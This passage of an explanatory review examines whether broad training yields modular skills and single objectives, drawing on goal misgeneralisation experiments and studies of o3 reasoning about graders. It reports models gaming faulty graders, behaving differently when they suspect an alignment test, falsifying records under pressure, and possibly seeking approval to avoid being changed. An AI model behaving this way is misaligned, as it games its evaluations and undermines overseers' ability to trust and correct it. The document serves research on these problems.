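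Both studies used supervised training, in which the networks learned from the correct output at each moment. This gives much more detailed feedback than an occasional reward. The tasks also had obvious shared components, because researchers had built them from a small set of operations such as waiting, comparing and reversing. The results show that separate parts can form without anyone building them in, under conditions that favor their formation.

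### Skills in trained policies

Something similar to the combined instructions appears in reinforcement learning. Hua, Chen and Xu (2022), in *Simple Emergent Action Representations from Multi-Task Policy Training*, trained simulated robots to move at different speeds, in different directions or in different ways. Their policy turned the robot's current state into one list of numbers and the identity of the task into another. A shared network then combined the lists to choose the forces at the joints.

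After training, the researchers blended the lists for two tasks:

z = normalise(βz₁ + (1 − β)z₂)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the lists for the two tasks, β sets the proportions, and "normalise" rescales the result to a length of 1. After the researchers searched for a suitable β, blending "run at 1 metre per second" with "run at 2 metres per second" gave speeds of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.7 metres per second without further training. They also blended running backwards with jumping, and after some attempts the robot jumped as it ran. A blend of walking and standing made it walk upright, with pauses to keep its balance.

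The policy could also learn new tasks in three or fewer rounds of adaptation by adjusting only the task list, so the rest of the network must have been able to produce a range of movements that the training tasks hadn't specified.

However, the designers had already separated the task from the robot's state. They forced every task list to have the same length and added noise to make nearby lists behave alike. Removing these constraints one at a time showed that the fixed length improved blending and the noise made training more stable. Training did produce the orderly arrangement of tasks, but in a space designed to encourage it. The arrangement is also evidence that information is well organised, not that running and jumping use separate machinery. The smooth change from one speed to another suggests that different speeds share machinery.

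Other engineers build the modules in. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Soft Modularization*, divided a policy into layers of small modules and added a second network, the router, to decide how strongly to connect them. The input to module i in the next layer is

gᵢ = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ max(0, Wⱼgⱼ)

where gⱼ is the input to module j in the current layer, Wⱼ contains that module's parameters, and pᵢⱼ is the weight the router assigns to the connection. The weights into each module add up to 1. The router receives the task's label and the current state, so the same modules can combine differently for different tasks or at different moments.

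The researchers trained this policy and several alternatives on sets of 10 and 50 robot-arm tasks, with either fixed or variable goals. The table gives average success rates.

| Design | 10 tasks, fixed goals | 10 tasks, variable goals | 50 tasks, fixed goals | 50 tasks, variable goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared network | 44.0% | 42.6% | 31.4% | 28.3% |
| Shared network with a separate output for each task | 85.0% | 67.4% | 35.5% | 34.2% |
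| Hard routing: one module per layer | 20.8% | 27.0% | 22.9% | 29.1% |
| Soft routing, two layers of two modules | 87.0% | 71.8% | 59.5% | 60.4% |
| Soft routing, four layers of four modules | 86.7% | 68.4% | 60.0% | 61.0% |

With 10 tasks, soft routing was only slightly better than giving each task its own output. It was far better with 50 tasks, although the shared networks had trained on twice as much experience. On the 50 tasks with fixed goals, a shared network with 4.2 times as many parameters as the soft-routing policy reached only 50.3 per cent.

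If ordinary training reliably produced reusable parts, building them in should add little, so the gain is some evidence, though not proof, that they don't form reliably. The comparison measured success rates, not internal structure, and the shared networks might have formed modules, but too few or too slowly. The modular design might also help by making training easier. McLean and colleagues later found that an ordinary network outperformed more elaborate designs once it had as many parameters, which further weakens the inference.

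Hard routing did worst in three of the four settings, so modules don't always help. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results to unstable training, because a router that must pick one module at a time adds more randomness to the search for good actions.

Building modules also doesn't ensure that each one learns a recognisable job. The router gave similar routes to similar tasks, such as opening and closing a drawer. This is good evidence that related tasks used the modules in similar ways, but it doesn't show what any one module contributed. To learn that, an experimenter would have to disable modules one at a time and record which tasks failed.

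Experiments of that kind on policies trained by reward seem to be rare. The Sokoban network is a partial example. Erasing its path channels did far more damage than erasing its other channels, which separates planning from the rest of the network's work, but the network had only one kind of task. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained policies to navigate small grid worlds. Distinct modules formed for movement along different axes, and altering their weights changed the behaviour as expected. But the researchers had added a pressure for modular wiring to the reward by encouraging few and short connections, much as Clune and colleagues had.

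### Modular wiring, tangled function

Béna and Goodman (2021) found in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* that modular wiring is not generally enough to make the parts of a network specialise. Their network had two densely connected halves with a limited number of links between them. Each half had its own input, and the halves had to exchange information to solve the task.

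The halves specialised only when there were extremely few links between them. With even a moderate number, both halves took part in both jobs. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, an account of the early experiments, concludes that a map of the brain's connections isn't enough to identify its functional modules.

High Q scores can therefore be misleading in larger networks. Suppose a network has two halves of 100 units each, with all 10,000 possible connections inside each half and 2,000 connections between the halves. About 91 per cent of the connections stay inside a half, so Q is 0.41, almost the same as in the networks that evolved with a connection cost. But 2,000 connections can carry a great deal of information. A network with a few units and a similar Q might have only one or two connections between its groups.

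Béna and Goodman also found that the parts specialised only if the environment had features that the network could usefully treat separately, and that they specialised more readily when the network's resources were tight. This is consistent with the evolutionary results, in which modules emerged when the problem had separate halves and connections were penalised. A large policy trained on many tasks may face separable problems without having tight resources.

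### One image from two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic doubt in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They compared pairs of small networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so its weights determine the whole picture. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the variants they liked. The researchers trained the other with gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture.

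The outputs were essentially identical, but the networks were very different inside. In the Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth while leaving the rest of the face recognisable. In its counterpart, changing a weight usually distorted several unrelated features at once. Kumar and colleagues call the counterpart's structure a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of the face, in several unconnected places. It is also entangled, because features that should be independent affect one another.

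The comparison is strong evidence that perfect performance on a task doesn't imply well-organised parts, but much weaker evidence about agents trained on many tasks. The network trained by gradient descent only had to draw one skull with its mouth in one position. Its training didn't favour a weight that controls the mouth over one that disturbs the whole face, so there was no generalisation pressure towards the tidier arrangement.

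The Picbreeder network's ancestors drew other pictures, and visitors kept those that looked promising, which probably favoured networks in which small changes produced interesting variations. The tidier network was the one that had passed through many different goals, which could support the case for breadth, but mutation and human taste also shaped it, so the experiment can't show how much the variety contributed. The researchers also picked a few striking pictures, and a random sample might show a smaller contrast.

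Kumar and colleagues suggest that large networks may have the same problem, and that it could make them worse at generalising and at learning new things. But large networks may avoid it because they train on so many examples that they don't have the capacity to learn each regularity several times. Johnston and Fusi's results partly support this, since their networks developed a shared code once they had enough related tasks. However, a network with a shared code for its input may still use separate machinery to act on it.

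Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, found some evidence that common networks often fail to reuse the same weights for the same function. They developed a method that searches for the weights a trained network needs for a particular function. In a network that had to add either of two pairs of numbers, for example, they found largely separate weights for each pair.

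*On the specialization of neural modules* reaches a compatible conclusion for simplified networks in which every layer is linear. Its proofs cover a family of datasets with a systematic rule to find. Under gradient descent, networks without built-in modules don't learn a fully systematic solution, even though one is available to them. Adding built-in modules makes it possible to learn one, but only under certain conditions.

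Neither study trained agents by reward, and adding two pairs of numbers offers far less variety than fifty robot-arm tasks. With only two uses for addition, a network can learn it twice with little waste. The waste would grow with every further use, so the same test on a policy trained on dozens of tasks that all involve grasping would show much more clearly whether breadth leads to shared parts.

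## Does broad training produce one objective or many?

A policy that uses the same internal mechanism for grasping in fifty robot-arm tasks could still be pursuing one outcome or fifty. We can't tell which from the reward it earned in training, just as we couldn't tell from reward whether the agent in the maze was heading for the lamp or for the corner where the lamp usually was. Two essays make opposite predictions about how an agent's aims change as its tasks become more varied.

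### What the updates reinforce

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents probably won't have reward as their main aim. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose to get reward without completing the task over completing the task and getting no reward. This definition depends on the agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without representing reward internally.

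Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. When the robot is rewarded, its network is processing information about rubbish, bins and its own arm, so the training update strengthens tendencies such as picking up rubbish that is in view. Later, the robot may learn that the button triggers these updates. Turner asks why it would then seize the button. Predictions about reward played no part in its earlier successes, so training has not strengthened any tendency to act on them. Rewards for other tasks would build other tendencies in the same way, each tied to the circumstances in which it led to reward.

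Turner argues that although training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. He adds that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing creatures that aim to pass them on.

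He also expects a capable agent to protect the aims it already has. A robot that cared about tidying could foresee that pressing its own button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons, so it would leave the button alone. This step assumes much more than the rest of the argument, because it requires the agent to understand its own training.

In a note added in 2023, Turner limits the post to model-free policy-gradient training, which includes the common algorithms REINFORCE and PPO. He thinks the main lessons apply more widely, but that the training method will affect which aims develop. He also concedes that if an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, thinking about reward could help with both, so both tasks might strengthen such thinking, while each task strengthens its own routines only in its own context. He acknowledges that he hadn't analysed agents that start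 out as language models.

Even within that scope, an agent can learn to respond to reward. Duan and colleagues trained recurrent networks on bandit problems, and the networks received each reward as an input and used it to choose the next lever. But getting reward is the task in a bandit problem, so those networks never had to choose between reward and the task, which is the choice in Turner's definition.

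Turner wrote that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it. He withdrew this as a general claim in November 2022 and now says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. OpenAI's *Extra Material* proves that, averaged over many episodes, an action gets credit only for the rewards that follow it, but crediting an action is not the same as crediting the computation that led to it.

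A policy with two weights shows the difference. In a game where an agent must find a coin, let the probability of stepping right be

π = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

where x₁ is 1 if the agent sees the coin to its right, −1 if it sees the coin to its left and 0 if the coin is out of view. The other input, x₂, is always 1, so w₂ is a plain tendency to go right. After a rewarded step to the right, the update changes the weights in proportion to (1 − π)x₁ and (1 − π)x₂. If w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0, only the coin influences the choice, yet a rewarded step towards a visible coin raises both weights equally.

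Suppose both weights start at zero, and the agent takes five steps right but sees the coin only before the last one. With a reward of 1 and an update size of 0.2, w₂ rises to 0.5 and w₁ to 0.1, so the agent acquires both tendencies, and the one that was useful more often is stronger. If the coin later appears behind the agent, the agent will still step right with a probability of about 0.60.

### The case for a single objective

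*In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* predicts that sufficiently varied training will replace such collections with one objective. A "wrapper-mind" is an agent whose skills and knowledge all serve one fixed goal. The essay responds to criticism of that idea, including nostalgebraist's *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (2022). It writes R for the rule that decides what training rewards, and its argument has five steps:

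1. Training corrects an agent when it does badly, so over time it tends towards agents that need little correction.
2. Rules of thumb for one environment aim at a stand-in for R, which works as long as the stand-in and R coincide.
3. If the environments are varied enough, and some are entirely new to the agent, every stand-in will come apart from R somewhere.
4. The agent will do badly there, and training will correct it.
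5. Only an agent that represents R, and works out how to pursue it in each new environment, will avoid these corrections.

The essay adds a sixth step to explain why the agent would pursue no other goal. Some environments leave the agent barely enough resources to succeed. If it puts any effort into another goal, it will fail in those environments, and training will weaken that goal in proportion to how much it distracts the agent.

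In the discussion that followed, the essayist explained that R didn't mean the reward signal itself. Suppose an agent trains on boat races, then races in space, races with unfamiliar controls, and races it can win only by designing a ship or coaching a pilot. The rewarded outcomes have little in common except winning, so the essayist expects the agent to represent winning. If training instead rewarded winning in some races and punished it in others for no apparent reason, the shortest description of what the rewarded outcomes shared might be the reward rule.

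This is the argument from generalisation pressure applied to goals. An agent with limited memory can't store a separate aim for every situation, so it needs a way to generate suitable aims as it goes. According to the essay, real training will probably fall short of this ideal, perhaps stopping halfway as human development does, and the agent might settle on something close to R instead of R itself.

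### What training may fail to correct

The argument conflates the structure of an agent's goals with their content. A critic in the discussion pointed out that an agent could have one fixed goal that merely correlates with R. If the agent were clever enough to see what training rewards, it could do as well in training as an agent that pursued R. The same reward history is therefore compatible with many objectives, including single goals that the designers never intended.

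The essayist replied that each additional environment rules out some of these alternatives, and that with full diversity only R would remain. The critic called this a tautology, because if an agent ends up with a different goal, one can always say that its environments weren't diverse enough. For the claim to predict anything, someone has to say in advance how much diversity is enough. The critic also doubted that any practical amount would be enough, and suggested that too much variation might keep a policy from settling on anything.

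Another objection is that a reinforcement learning agent partly creates its own training data. In the racing game CoastRunners, a boat that happens to circle a lagoon can score points by doing so. The points reinforce circling, so the boat rarely reaches the finish line and has little chance to learn that finishing brings a higher reward. Similarly, a chess program that has learned to protect its king would probably never expose it to enemy pawns, so it would never receive, or learn from, a new reward for doing so.

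The mathematics of policy gradients supports this objection. Suppose an agent chooses the better of two actions with probability p, and the better action earns d more reward. The average push towards the better action is then

p(1 − p)d

If the agent chooses both actions equally often, this comes to 0.25d. If it chooses the better action once in a hundred times, the push is about 0.0099d, roughly 25 times weaker. An established habit can therefore make the correction in the fourth step very slow, and if the agent never tries the better action, there is no correction.

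The essayist partly agreed, but replied that an agent can't become highly capable without exploring widely. A boat that always circled once before winning might keep the habit, but training would improve its circling only where that helped it win. This is a reasonable answer for habits that reduce reward, but it doesn't distinguish between goals that lead to the same reward.

### A coin that moved

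Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how agents behave when two such goals no longer coincide. They trained agents on modified Procgen games in which the rewarded object always came with some other feature, then separated the two.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin is somewhere else | Usually ignored the coin and went to the end |
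| Maze | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese is anywhere | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | The target is a yellow line | There is a yellow gem and a red line | Usually chose the gem (89% of 102 cases) |
| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

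The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong outcome. To distinguish it from incompetence, they use the agent's path to estimate the probability that it was pursuing some goal rather than following a fixed rule with no goal. In a small grid, this probability was over 99.9 per cent for an agent that went straight to the goal's old position, and about 7 per cent for an agent that had memorised one sequence of moves and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The definition covers only behaviour, and the experiments don't show whether the agents searched for plans internally.

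In the keys and chests task, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and half the keys in the test were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys because it found them more often than it opened chests. The plain tendency to go right in the two-weight example became stronger for a similar reason.

In CoinRun, PPO used the same rewards to train an agent's policy to move right and its critic to assign high value to being at the end wall. The critic predicted high reward near that wall whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers let the agent walk through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 cases, although the critic's prediction had peaked just before the wall.

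*CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, measures how little the coin mattered. An agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The high baseline shows that an agent often picks up the coin just by passing through, and even the trained agent's small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding obstacles.

Training on 100,000 CoinRun levels normally produces an agent that can finish almost any new level. But the coin was at the end of every training level, so training could not correct an agent that simply ran to the right. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, agents went for the coin much more reliably, and more randomisation helped further.

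That is a surprisingly large effect for such a small change in reward. An agent that ignored the coin but picked it up by accident at the 2023 baseline rate would lose less than 1 per cent of its possible reward in the mixed training set. Theorems based on average regret are compatible with an agent ignoring anything so rare, but in this game training by gradient descent evidently was sensitive to it. This supports the wrapper-mind argument's claim that training corrects stand-ins once they fail, but it is much weaker support for the conclusion that one objective will be left at the end.

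Results from the maze suggest why. The researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a square region in the top right and gradually enlarged the region. As the region grew, agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept using location as a stand-in for the cheese until the region was quite large. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that success came more easily in CoinRun, where agents trained with coins spread over the last 20 per cent of the level could find coins anywhere in it.

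The layout of the games probably explains part of the difference. An agent that ran right until it saw a coin, then fetched it, would do well in both CoinRun tests, because it starts at the left and most coins lie along its way. In a maze, an agent that headed for the corner until it saw the cheese could take a turn that led away from it. So the CoinRun agents may have kept their tendency to run right and added a tendency to fetch coins they see. A good score on moved coins shows that running right no longer hurts performance in that test, but not that the agents have lost the tendency.

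### Two goals in one maze network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), supervised by Turner, studied the internals of one of these maze agents in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The network has 3.5 million parameters and was trained on 100,000 mazes, with the cheese always somewhere in the top-right 5-by-5 squares.

The researchers tested the network on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner forked at some point. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 per cent of the time. The network was more likely to reach the cheese when it was close to the corner, few steps from the fork, or close to the fork in a straight line.

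Straight-line distance is the surprising factor, because walls can make nearby cheese a long walk away, and an agent optimised for the quickest reward would respond only to the number of steps. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. The evidence for this influence is modest, because leaving straight-line distance out of the model lowered its accuracy only to 81.7 per cent.

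Halfway through the network, one layer has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that corresponds roughly to the maze. Eleven of these channels appeared to track the cheese. In 200 mazes, the researchers replaced the activity in those channels with activity from another maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The contrast was smaller over every open square in 30 mazes, where the action probabilities changed by an average of 1.26 per cent for cheese in random places and 0.88 per cent for cheese in the same place.

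They then changed a single value out of the layer's 32,768, setting one cell of one channel to +5.5. The network often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this more systematically, they removed the cheese and calculated

(π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t)

where π₁ to πₜ are the probabilities that the network gives to each move on the direct route to the target. In 13 by 13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These are averages per move, not success rates. A network that gave each correct move a probability of 0.647 would complete a ten-move route without a mistake only about 1.3 per cent of the time.

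Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. Targets far from the route to the top right corner were harder to reach by any method, as expected if the corner still attracted the agent.

The researchers could adjust the two pulls separately, but each in only one direction. They recorded the layer's activity with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the network ran. This made the network much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner made it more likely to go there, and doing both at once produced both effects. The same method didn't strengthen the pull of the cheese or weaken the pull of the corner.

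These results fit Turner's prediction better than the wrapper-mind prediction. One network contained at least two aims, and features of the maze influenced which one guided its behavior. But subtracting the cheese signal usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, so the edits may have changed what the network detected without changing anything like a preference. The network uses an internal record of where the cheese is, but these results don't establish whether it also has a separate record of how much cheese matters.

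Mini and colleagues also examined networks trained with the cheese in regions of different sizes, up to 15 by 15. The networks trained with the two smallest regions, 1 by 1 and 2 by 2, didn't pursue cheese outside the top right part of the maze. All the others did, but they were all less attracted to cheese far from the corner than to cheese near it. Training with a wider range of positions seems to have added an attraction to cheese without removing the attraction to the corner. The data for each network came from only about 550 mazes, and the researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from the size of the effects.

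### Reasoning about the grader

The maze and CoinRun agents received only images, so they had little opportunity to represent the process that rewarded them. Language models first learn from text, including many descriptions of tests, grading and machine learning. Engineers then train them by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and many other tasks, using a program or another model to grade their answers. The rewarded answers to such different tasks may have little in common except that a grader accepted them.

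This could happen in practice because graders are imperfect. Suppose the automatic tests for a programming task contain an error, so that only an incorrect program passes. Doing the task and satisfying the grader then require different programs, and the update favours satisfying the grader. Such a task is like a CoinRun level with a moved coin, but it separates reward from the task the designers intended. Training on a wider range of tasks with unreliable graders could therefore strengthen the aim of satisfying the grader instead of doing the intended task.

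Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) published evidence that models reason more about graders as this kind of training goes on. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, they studied part of the reinforcement learning that produced the company's o3 model. This part aimed only at improving capabilities and came before any safety training. They define "metagaming" as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given, and they measured it in the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

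Metagaming increased both in tests of the model's capabilities and in tests of whether it would misbehave. In the misbehavior tests, the model mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment in 20.6 per cent of responses, up from 2 per cent, although the training included no environments of that kind. Metagaming also increased where the reasoning length stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. Later training runs at OpenAI showed similar increases.

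The rise depended on the situation. In one version of a test, the researchers told the model that it was taking an evaluation and that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment. In another, scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment. Reasoning about being in an evaluation increased significantly during training only in the first version.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also compared the late checkpoint with the o3 model that OpenAI deployed after safety training. The figures are the shares of responses before and after that training.

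| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| A programming task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Questions on which a high score leads to restrictions on the model | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Pressure to falsify records that exceed a limit | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The steep fall in the last row could mean that the model learned to behave well for better reasons, or that it stopped writing such reasoning down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet distinguish these explanations. The reasoning was rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled conversations with OpenAI's coding assistant and 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT responses.

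These figures describe what a model wrote, so inferring a motive from them is risky. Metagaming accompanied both good and bad behaviour. During the capabilities training, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about the same in many of the tests for misbehaviour, while successful cheating in the training environments remained very rare. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that the reason for a misaligned action often can't be determined from the model's written reasoning. *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, a critical essay, examines the published transcripts and questions whether they show metagaming.

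### Changing what the model believes

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how the grader influences a model without relying on what the model wrote. They define reward-seeking as modeling the grader and acting on beliefs about what it rewards. To change those beliefs, they further trained a model on invented articles and textbooks that presented a claim as fact.

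For example, one copy of the model learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in the programming language Python, while the developer prefers ordinary loops. Another copy learned the opposite. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share of comprehensions when the developer prefers them)

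If the first copy used comprehensions 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap would be 50 points. The opposing preference is meant to rule out simpler explanations. If the articles had mentioned only the grader, the model might have assumed that users wanted comprehensions too, or might have used them just because it had recently seen them mentioned so often.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. The grader gap tended to grow from early checkpoints to late ones. When they set the other authorities (the user, the developer and an invented European regulation) against one another, the gaps stayed small and changed less. So the model had become more responsive to graders, without a similar change in how it responded to authority in general.

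The effect also appeared outside programming style, in two tests of honesty. The researchers instilled in each checkpoint the belief either that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what or that it rewarded honesty. Which belief they instilled made little difference to how honestly the early checkpoint behaved but a large difference to the late one.

To check the measure, the researchers used models that others had deliberately trained to exploit faulty graders. One of these, based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less in a second model, which seemed to have learned the habit less thoroughly. Because a model without this special training can also have a substantial gap, the change in the gap over training is more informative than its size at any one time.

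On this evidence, a consideration that applies across many tasks can gain influence during training. The wrapper-mind argument depends on something like this happening, and Turner's remark about mazes and sonnets is compatible with it. But this influence falls well short of a single objective, since the tendency to reason about graders varied greatly from test to test. The evidence also doesn't show that breadth was responsible, because both studies followed o3 through training, and the later checkpoints had trained for longer. Nobody appears to have compared models trained for equally long on few and on many kinds of task.

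One case from Højmark and colleagues closely resembles the choice in Turner's definition. A user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. A model that reliably chose this way would be a reward optimizer under Turner's definition, whatever its reasons.

Those reasons remain unknown. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues deliberately include both motives in their definition. Either kind of model would change its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader changed, so the grader gap can't distinguish between them.
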